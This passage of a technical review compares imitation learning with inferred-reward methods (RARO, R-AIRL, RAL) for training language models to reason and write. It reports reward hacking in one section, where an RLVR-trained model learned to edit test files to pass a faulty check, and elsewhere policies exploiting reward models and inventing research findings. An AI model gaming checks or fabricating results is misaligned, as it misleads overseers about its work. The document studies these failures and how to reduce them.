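$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,z),$$

and there are far too many to add up. In practice SFT avoids the sum by training the model to give the answer straight away.

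RARO gives a reward $r(a,q)$ to the answer alone, and reinforcement learning finds reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers. Cai and colleagues show that, for a policy that is optimal for the current reward, the likelihood of the expert's answers has the gradient

$$\nabla L=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla r(a,q)\big]\Big),$$

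where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is the same comparison of expert and learner that drives maximum-entropy IRL, with whole answers in place of taxi routes.

The reward comes from a critic, a language model that also reasons before judging. In the simplest design, the critic reads one answer and classifies it as the expert's or the policy's. This becomes harder as the policy improves, because the critic has nothing to compare the answer with. If the policy matched the expert, the critic could do no better than chance, and the policy would receive random rewards.

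Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic both answers to the same question and let it declare a tie. On the arithmetic and mathematics tasks they used these rewards:

| The critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Picking an answer gives the critic an expected reward of $p$, where $p$ is its probability of being correct, so declaring a tie gives a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below 0.55. When the answers are indistinguishable, a guess gives the critic 0.5 on average and a tie gives it 0.55. A tie also gives the policy a steady 0.6, instead of a 0 or 1 that depends on the critic's guess.

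Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, with separate reasoning for each.
2. The critic compares every answer with the expert's.
3. An algorithm called GRPO makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.
4. GRPO updates the critic in the same way, using its own rewards. Half of its pairs contain fresh answers and half contain answers from earlier rounds.

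The old answers in step 4 prevent the policy from returning to a trick that the critic no longer detects. One network serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory. A RARO training step took 15 percent longer than an RLVR step on the arithmetic task and 32 percent longer on the mathematics task. RARO also needed more steps on the arithmetic task, because the critic must learn to tell the answers apart before its judgments are useful.

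### Arithmetic, mathematics and poetry

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, none of which had been trained specifically for reasoning. In the Countdown task, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2.0 percent of the test problems at the start, 40.7 percent after SFT and 54.4 percent after RARO. It reached 57.7 percent after RLVR, which checks each expression exactly.

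The trained model had learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried one combination after another, noting whether each came out too high or too low, and on the twentieth attempt found $48/(19-(11+6))$. The SFT model didn't search in this way. On Countdown, both RARO and RLVR did worse with the 3-billion-parameter model (49.7 and 53.5 percent, respectively) than with the 1.5-billion one. Cai and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

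They ran the other two tasks, DeepMath and poetry, at all three sizes. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, each with a prompt that GPT-5 wrote to fit it. GPT-5 also compared the model's poems with the published ones, and the win rate is the percentage of test prompts on which it chose the model's poem.

| Percent | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry wins, 1.5B | Poetry wins, 3B | Poetry wins, 7B |
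|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning added | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| DPO, expert against model | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

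RARO beat SFT in every column, and every other method that had no verifier. On DeepMath it stayed 7 to 10 points below RLVR.

DeepMath is useful for testing RARO, but a developer wouldn't need RARO to train on it. Each demonstration is a final answer, so the developer can check a new answer by comparing it with the demonstration, which is essentially what RLVR does. The critic may have learned to make a similar comparison. When the policy's answer is the same as the expert's, the critic can't tell them apart and should declare a tie. But the critic settled into declaring ties about 70 percent of the time, probably much more often than the two answers agreed, so matching answers probably don't explain all of the ties.

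The poetry result is more relevant to tasks without a verifier, but harder to interpret. GPT-5 may favour qualities that human readers care less about, and no human readers checked its judgments. But the training reward came from the critic, so the policy wasn't trained directly on GPT-5's judgments. The gap between methods was sometimes much narrower when GPT-5 scored each poem out of 100. At 3 billion parameters, RARO scored 71.9 and DPO 69.8, although RARO's win rate was more than twice DPO's. Training on poetry was also unstable, and rewards rose and fell as the policy and critic alternately outperformed each other.

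The critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick the winners in a knockout tournament between them. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. Cloning produces no critic, and the cloned model's accuracy stayed at about 42 percent under the same procedure.

To find out which parts of the design matter, they removed one part at a time from the 1.5-billion model on DeepMath.

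| Version | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No old answers for the critic | 35.4 |

The choice of test problems alone gives each figure a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the effects of the tie option and the shared network could be due to chance. The last three changes hurt performance more, making the method only about as good as SFT (35.7 percent). Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without old answers, training began to oscillate after about 300 steps and eventually collapsed. An adversarial reward evidently isn't enough by itself, and a developer who builds a simpler version may do no better than SFT.

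### Is it the reward or the reasoning?

The comparison between RARO and SFT changes two things at once. RARO replaces copying with an inferred reward, and it lets the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answers. SFT, in these experiments, trains the model to answer immediately. This difference matters because a task like making 24 from four numbers is hard to do without writing out intermediate steps.

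Countdown shows how much depends on the reasoning:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RARO, percent correct | 33.1 | 40.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| SFT, percent correct | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

RARO did worse than SFT with 256 tokens and equally well with 512, and its whole advantage came from longer reasoning. The inferred reward may still matter, because the model has to learn somehow to use the extra tokens well. But these results don't show whether it could have learned this by imitation.

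Two of the baselines address this question. In one, "SFT with reasoning added", the starting model wrote an explanation for each expert answer, and SFT then trained it to reproduce both the explanation and the answer. But the starting model is small, and if it can't solve a problem, its explanation of the expert's answer is unlikely to be good training data. This baseline reached only 12.5 percent on Countdown, though at 7 billion parameters it beat plain SFT on DeepMath by 6 points.

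The "likelihood reward" is the fairer test. The model writes its own reasoning, and the reward depends on how probable the expert's answer then becomes. In one version the reward is based on the log-probability, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(a\mid q,z)\big]\ \le\ \log\sum_z\pi(z\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,z)=\log\pi(a\mid q).$$

Raising the left side therefore raises a lower bound on the cloning objective, so this baseline is close to cloning in which the model can reason before answering. It uses the same demonstrations, reasoning budget and reinforcement learning algorithm as RARO, but no critic. On DeepMath at 7 billion parameters, it scored 49.3 percent, between SFT's 42.3 and RARO's 57.5. About 7 points of RARO's 15-point lead over SFT seem to come from letting the model reason, and about 8 from the critic.

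That split applies only to DeepMath, where each problem has one right answer. On Countdown, the model trained with the likelihood reward scored 2.2 percent, hardly better than the starting model. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's probabilities carried too little information. Another possible cause is that Countdown problems can have several right answers. For example, $48/(19-11-6)$ is as correct as $48/(19-(11+6))$, but a reward for predicting the expert's exact expression counts reasoning that leads to the other one as a failure, whereas a critic can accept both. Joshi and colleagues analysed this situation, in which cloning needlessly learns the expert's arbitrary choice among correct answers.

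The experiments lack a baseline that copies an expert's *reasoning*. DeepMath comes with worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them for every method because RARO isn't designed to use them. The experiments therefore don't show whether a developer who has such solutions could do just as well by copying them.

### When the demonstrations include the reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with their IRL method, R-AIRL. SFT trained the model to copy the expert's written reasoning and answer. R-AIRL used the same demonstrations to train a critic that scores reasoning, then trained the policy on those scores. They tested both methods on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions).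 People wrote the GSM8K solutions, and language models wrote the demonstrations for the other two.

The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. Scoring only the last token was the most reliable choice and gave these results, in percent correct:

| Test and model | SFT on expert reasoning | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
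| GSM8K, Llama 3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

When SFT could copy expert reasoning, R-AIRL beat it in seven of the nine settings. The gain was 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. On the other two tests, R-AIRL's wins were by less than 2 points, within the margin of error, and Llama did better with SFT on both.

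Even the GSM8K gain may partly reflect harm done by SFT. These models could already reason step by step, and copying terse human solutions may have taught them to reason less. Something similar seems to have happened in Cai and colleagues' experiments, where SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 44.2 to 42.3 percent. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SFT and IQ-Learn learned from the same written solutions and their results differed only slightly, which is also consistent with this explanation.

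R-AIRL's reward also relies on more than the difference between expert and model. To keep the critic from just recognising style, Fanconi and colleagues labelled a model's reasoning good if it reached the expert's final answer and bad otherwise. They added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that expert style alone would not earn a high score. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31 percent without the answer comparison and 56 percent with it.

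The method learns from demonstrations alone, since comparing answers with the expert's requires no extra data. But when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, checking that it matches the expert's is in effect a verifier. This check isn't available for essays, because two excellent essays may have almost no sentences in common. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can extract a useful reward from expert reasoning when answers are easy to compare, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for open-ended tasks, where developers most need such a reward.

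The reward was also useful for choosing among solutions. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained model write 16 solutions per question and used its critic to choose one. This improved on a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by as much as 17.4 points. Critics also helped to pick solutions on tests they hadn't been trained on, in every combination the researchers tried. SFT doesn't produce a separate scorer of this kind, so a developer who plans to sample many answers may prefer IRL even when the trained policies are equally good.

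Scoring every token made the reward better at locating mistakes but often worse for training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4 percent on GSM8K when trained with that reward, less than half its result when only the last token was scored.

### Adding demonstrations to a verifier

Demonstrations can also supply what a verifier leaves out. A program that passes its tests may still be unreadable, and a proof that checks may be longer than it needs to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two sources of reward by multiplying them:

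$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes the check}]\times D(\phi(y),x).$$

Here $D$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ came from the demonstrations, and $\phi$ selects the features of the answer that the classifier receives. The reward is zero if the answer fails the check, even if the classifier rates it as human. If the answer passes, the reward is 0.5 when the classifier can't distinguish it from a demonstration and 0.1 when the classifier rates it as very likely machine-made. The classifier is trained alongside the policy, as in GAIL.

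The researchers tested this on bug fixing with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 22,000 human corrections to short Python programs. The combined method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as RLVR alone. But the model trained with RLVR alone learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to, while the model trained with the combined method made small changes like those of the human programmers.

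Another experiment used a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty check. The model returned both its solution and the test file, so it could pass by editing the test, and with RLVR it learned to do so. The usual precaution is to start from an SFT model and penalise the policy for moving away from it, but with every penalty that Damani and colleagues tried, the model still cheated more than 96 percent of the time. With the combined method, it cheated about 1 percent of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Once cheating became common during training, it indicated that the model had written the answer, so the classifier began to score answers that cheated lower.

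The penalty failed because it compares the models token by token. An answer that edits a test file can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty for it is small. The classifier takes the whole answer as input, and its output can depend mainly on the edit.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the classifier's reward alone, with no verifier, and the results count against IRL. On bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits but didn't become more accurate. The researchers conclude that editing style is visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. The classifier alone also brought no meaningful gain in accuracy on the number puzzle.

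The most likely reason RARO succeeded at arithmetic and mathematics while this classifier failed is the design of the judge. RARO's critic reasons before giving a verdict and sees the expert's answer next to the policy's, whereas Damani and colleagues' classifier reads one answer at a time and outputs a probability directly. Both of these features of RARO's critic are among those whose removal reduced RARO to the level of SFT. But the tasks also differ, and spotting a subtle bug may be harder than checking that an expression equals 24, so only a test of both judges on the same task could settle whether the judge's design explains the difference.

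### A benchmark that copying nearly solved

All of these studies looked for tasks on which SFT falls short, but on some tasks it hardly does. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model reads the settings and logs of a broken AI training run and must identify what went wrong. A program grades each part of the answer, giving a score between 0 and 1.

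The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 perfect demonstrations. One pass of this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the average score on the hard test problems from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting model, with the grading program as the reward, raised it to only 0.314. This surprised the researchers, so they changed their question and committed in writing, before running the main experiment, to measuring what reinforcement learning adds after SFT.

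In that experiment, the model scored 0.828 on the hard set after two passes of SFT and 0.830 after 60 further steps of reinforcement learning. On the problem types chosen for the main test, the gain was 0.22 points on a scale of 100 (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so it could well be zero. On problems with unfamiliar wording and settings, the gain was 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68). Sixty steps of reinforcement learning without any demonstrations left the model about 50 points behind SFT.

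The cloned model's remaining mistakes may explain why so little changed. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question. If a model makes the same mistake in every attempt, all the attempts get the same score, and GRPO has no better one to reinforce. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that SFT hadn't fully solved, three separate attempts received identical scores.

This study used a given reward rather than an inferred one, so it did not directly test how well IRL finds rewards. But as in Kumar and colleagues' robot experiments, the gain from the true reward roughly limits what an inferred one could add, and here that gain was close to zero. Training with an inferred reward would also face the same obstacle if the model kept repeating its mistakes.

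The conditions favoured SFT because the demonstrations were perfect and the required answers included intermediate calculations, so the model was trained to copy some of the working as well as the conclusion. The study used one small model, one training run and a short period of reinforcement learning, and Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to that scale. But on DeepMath, where the SFT demonstrations showed no working, RLVR beat SFT by 15 to 24 points. Before building a critic, a developer should therefore test how well SFT performs with demonstrations that show the steps.

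### Good examples, no verifier and no preference labels

A developer with a reliable verifier has little reason to infer a reward for correctness. Training on correct answers beat RARO on Countdown and DeepMath at every size tested, and beat R-AIRL in all nine of Fanconi and colleagues' settings. With such a verifier, demonstrations are more useful as a supplement that keeps the answers readable and discourages cheating.

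IRL is most attractive where good examples are plentiful but there is no verifier and no data comparing answers. Cai and colleagues suggest analytical writing, financial analysis, long scientific texts and the visible parts of websites as candidates.

These are also the tasks with the least evidence. Cai and colleagues' poems are the most favourable case. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with short stories, the classifier alone barely raised how often GPT-5.5, the judge model, preferred the model's story to a human one. With full stories as input, the classifier relied heavily on their length and training became unstable, so the researchers had to give it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Choosing what to summarise means deciding in advance which qualities of the expert's work matter, which is part of what IRL was supposed to infer.

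An existing language model can also act as the judge, without any inference from demonstrations. On the same stories, Damani and colleagues trained a policy to win comparisons decided by Google's Gemini. This policy won slightly more often than the combined method, which raised the win rate from 2 to 22 percent, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. For a developer who wants work that a general-purpose judge would rate highly, using that judge as the reward is simpler. IRL is easier to justify when the experts' standards differ from the judge's and their work is the only record of those standards.

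## Do larger and more capable systems need less imitation?

RARO's lead over SFT on DeepMath grew from about 6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 15 at 7 billion. If that trend continued, imitation would matter less as systems grew, and many researchers expect this for more general reasons. Christiano set out their case, before arguing against it, in *Learn policies or goals?*, one of his AI control essays on the website Arbital. They argue that goals should be easier to learn than policies, because the simplest description of a good policy is often a goal plus a model of the world. Data about the world and about what people want is also plentiful, while specialists' demonstrations are expensive. And a system that relies on people's judgment of its decisions never decides better than those people can judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,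 similarly argues that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better ways to reason.

The claim that larger systems need less imitation can mean several things:

- A stronger learner needs fewer demonstrations, because it can find good behaviour by practice.
- A stronger model infers a better reward from the same demonstrations.
- A learner that has overtaken the expert has nothing more to gain from copying.

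Only the claim about inferring rewards is directly about IRL. A learner can also train on a hand-written reward, and a learner that has surpassed its expert needs a new source of information, which may or may not be an inferred reward.

### A learner weaker than the expert

An example in Arbital's *Against mimicry* suggests that weak learners do not depend most on copying, even though they have little chance of working out good behaviour for themselves. A person training a robot stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in 5 percent of trials. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

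On most definitions of the best copy, the robot should fail every time. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5 percent of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. If $q$ is the distribution of the robot's behaviour and $p$ the person's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same ranking:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\begin{cases}\log(1/0.05)\approx 3.0 & \text{if the robot always fails}\\ \infty & \text{if it ever stacks slowly,}\end{cases}$$

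because the person never stacks slowly. The behaviour that the person would actually want gets the worst possible score.

Adversarial imitation has the same fault, although it is a form of IRL. Only the robot stacks slowly, so under GAIL a perfect classifier would give slow stacking a reward of 0, the lowest possible. A collapse could have come from either the robot or the human expert, so it always earns more than slow stacking.

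An inferred reward helps only if it also gives sensible scores to behaviour the person never demonstrated. A reward that depends only on whether the tower stands would favour slow stacking. But the developer has to choose to restrict the reward in this way, because the recordings don't show how much the person would mind waiting another 7 seconds. Christiano considers it reasonable to fall back on maximising either an inferred reward for outcomes or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour.

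Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* finds the same weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method, which assumes that the learner can optimise any candidate reward as well as the expert can. Suppose a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The algorithm may settle on a reward for collecting stars, since this perfectly distinguishes the human's play from the learner's. The learner then tries to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

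Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the expert to adapt to the learner. It is a game with three players:

1. Hugh, the human, performs the task, and always succeeds.
2. Arthur, the AI system, attempts the same task.
3. Eva, another AI system, guesses which of them produced each result.
4. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but without ever failing at the task.

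Hugh would soon start stacking the blocks slowly, since stacking them fast gives him away, and Arthur could then copy a successful attempt. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars. The method works only for tasks that both can do without Eva being able to tell them apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move at all, although each can move in his own way. The human also has to work out what the learner can do.

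### A learner that can match the expert

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* recommends mimicry for very powerful reasoners, because they can successfully imitate people, and human ratings for weak ones, because they are unlikely to fool the person rating them. This contradicts the claim that more capable systems need less imitation. Real systems are harder to classify because, as Christiano notes, they are likely to be very powerful in some respects and worse than humans in others.

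A capable learner may also have less reason to infer a reward as a separate step. A reward can be easier to learn than a policy because turning a reward into a policy takes planning, but a strong enough learner can do that planning itself. *Learn policies or goals?* illustrates this with an agent that has to choose actions alien overseers will approve of. The agent can watch the aliens, use IRL to infer what they value, and help them get it. In the long run it should win approval at least about as well as a system built around IRL, because it can use IRL where that works and depart from the inferred goal where it predicts the aliens would object.

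That argument is about approval, but *Against mimicry* makes a similar one about copying: a planning algorithm may help to predict which plan a person will follow. A large network trained only to imitate could therefore come to represent people's goals and plan towards them, if that improved its predictions. A separate reward model would then add little. In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, models of up to 6.9 billion parameters still gained from learning a reward first, but those models are small by current standards.

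### The expert's level as a ceiling

Once the learner is as good as the expert, matching the expert prevents it from improving further. Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees that the learner's score is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, so the learner can be only slightly worse or better than the expert. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the method also reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. The limit on improvement therefore applies to any method that aims to match the expert, including some forms of IRL. Only a learner that keeps the reward and optimises it further can surpass the expert.

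Christiano also mentions that IRL could treat human decisions as the product of a rational part and a flawed part, then replace the flawed part with better algorithms and a better model of the world. He finds the idea appealing but unproven. It is difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, the two parts can't be told apart from behaviour alone.

Christiano also questions whether the ceiling is fixed, since the expert can use AI too. For example, a person could direct one system that carries out basic movements, and recordings of this could train a second system to string those movements together. The second system would be copying a person working with an AI assistant, and the two together may be far more capable than the person alone. Repeating the process could raise the ceiling again. Christiano suspects that copying could make full use of AI's abilities, but calls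 this a big open question.

Developers already copy experts that aren't purely human. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly on recordings of robots that had improved through practice, and Cai and colleagues used GPT-5's answers as demonstrations. In these cases, copying passes on an improvement that came from somewhere else, and copying alone doesn't raise the limit on performance.

### Do larger judges infer better rewards?

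Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested whether the size of the judge matters. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), follows an adversarial loop like RARO's but uses separate networks for the judge and the policy, so the researchers could enlarge one without changing the other. The judge reads one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and outputs the letter A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it gives to A is the policy's reward. If the judge has recently been too accurate, it skips an update so the policy has time to catch up.

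Three of the tasks have exact checks, which the researchers hid from RAL. In one, the model multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, the number puzzle that Damani and colleagues used, it writes an arithmetic expression into a small program. In the third, it reads a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and gives the chemical formula. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. In each column of the table, the smaller judge is the same size as the policy.

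| Score out of 1 | Multiplication, 0.6B policy | Countdown-Code, 1.7B policy | SMILES to formula, 8B policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.773 (8B) |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |
| Verifier as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge multiplied by verifier | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |

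The larger judge gave better results on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse as training continued, while the 32-billion-parameter judge kept improving it. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, which suggests that their rewards were better and didn't merely happen to train better policies.

With the larger judges, RAL did about as well as training on the verifier, which RARO had not done. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL's small lead is within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer. Its lead on SMILES is larger. Bou and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO can't learn when a verifier marks every attempt wrong, whereas a judge can still rank a near miss above a wild guess.

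These results also change how we should interpret the earlier failures of Damani and colleagues' classifier and of RARO's simplified critics. RAL's judge works even though it doesn't reason either and evaluates one answer at a time. Size and longer training probably explain some of its success. But on Countdown-Code, the judge was also given only each submission's expression and whether the test file had changed, so there was little style to influence its judgments.

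It is less clear that the larger judges *inferred* more from the examples. The prompt for the Countdown-Code judge included the rules of the puzzle, and the one for multiplication described the reference answers as exact products, so neither judge had to infer what made an answer correct. They had to recognise a correct answer in a single step, without writing out any working, and larger networks are likely to be better at that. This would also explain why size mattered here but not in the summarisation experiments, where a small reward model picked summaries about as well as a large one.

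The comparison with SFT has the same problem as RARO's. SFT trained the model to give only the answer, with its reasoning switched off, and few networks can multiply four-digit numbers in one step. The score of 0.005 therefore shows how hard the task is without intermediate steps, and is little evidence about imitation in general. On Countdown-Code, the score includes 0.2 points for a readable but wrong answer. If every answer was readable, SFT solved about 31 percent of the puzzles and the best version of RAL solved about 85 percent.

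On SMILES, SFT beat every reinforcement learning method, including the one with an exact verifier. Each molecule has one correct formula, the model had nearly 18,000 examples, and counting atoms seems to need less written working than long multiplication. In such a case, the reference answer gives the model the exact output to learn, whereas a reward only scores the model's own guess. A better judge could narrow the gap, but training with the 32-billion-parameter judge still left the model 13 points behind SFT.

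#### A capable judge that stands still

Even a large judge isn't enough if its weights stay fixed. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. They trained one version of the model with a fixed commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. To help Haiku judge, they named the field in its prompt and had it compare each generated abstract with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a biomedical topic.

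When a 14-billion-parameter judge trained alongside the policy, the policy learned to write abstracts that were almost all biomedical and covered varied topics, although neither network was given the field. This is better evidence of inference from examples than the arithmetic tasks provide. The two judges also used different models and assigned rewards differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of continuing to train the judge. But it shows that a fixed judge can fail badly even with the right criteria.

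The most ambitious test used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from titles alone. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to pick out the generated one. Five leading language models mistook the generated abstract for the real one 35 percent of the time with RAL and 4 percent with SFT. Human scientists made this mistake 55 percent of the time with RAL, compared with 44 percent for the same model before training and 21 to 37 percent for three frontier models. The 11-point gain from training is modest given a margin of error of about 9 points, and the scientists didn't see SFT's abstracts.

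The abstracts also became more convincing partly by reporting preliminary findings that don't exist. Real applicants report such findings because they have them, but the judge could detect only that good abstracts contain them. A larger judge might flag more of the implausible findings, but it can't check whether anyone did the experiment.

### Finding good behaviour without demonstrations

The best-known case of a system that no longer needed imitation comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, given only the rules and no human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has an exact simulator and a clear reward, winning, so nobody had to infer the reward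 from an expert.

For language models, the closest parallel is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipped SFT, and trained it by reinforcement learning with rule-based checks of answers and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then built R1 using demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning. The table shows R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained only to imitate a few thousand worked examples, the same version after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the finished model.

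| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero | Copying only | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, percent | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, percent | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions, percent | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions, percent | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Competitive programming, rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

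R1-Zero, which was trained without demonstrations, did better on the mathematics and science tests than the version that began with them. This fits DeepSeek's hypothesis that human ways of reasoning restrict what a model explores. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because the other version was also rewarded for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its accuracy. Demonstrations were clearly useful elsewhere, since R1-Zero mixed Chinese with English, was hard to read and often failed to follow instructions. Even in mathematics, a few thousand examples raised the model's score most of the way from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

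R1-Zero is also poor evidence for inferring rewards. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable way to check answers, it went back to human demonstrations and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

#### Why a stronger starting model helps

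Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes 16 attempts, as R1-Zero did, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1.6 percent for $p=0.001$, 56 percent for $p=0.05$ and 97 percent for $p=0.2$. A weak model may therefore need demonstrations to raise $p$ before it can learn from practice, while a strong one can start practising immediately. This is the best argument for the view that stronger learners need fewer demonstrations.

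Several experiments are consistent with this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that showed a target behaviour 3.9 percent of the time failed to learn it from a sparse reward, while a version that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning started at 26.6 percent and succeeded. Both versions succeeded when the reward was denser. *Technical Report* (2025), on training models to write the programming language Q, found that reinforcement learning usually made a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse but helped larger ones.

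*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, reports the largest published comparison. Models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters were trained in the same way, without human demonstrations. The larger model reached 89 percent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one was still below 72 percent after 5,200. The smaller model also needed a hand-designed reward to set out its reasoning clearly and check its own work, whereas the larger one began to do so without one.

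Copying was still useful in both cases. When the 104-billion-parameter model copied reasoning written by the larger one, it scored 86 percent, far more than it had through its own practice. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes the same result for small models that copied R1. A small system may therefore depend on demonstrations more than a large one, and each large system that learns by practice becomes an expert that many small ones can copy.

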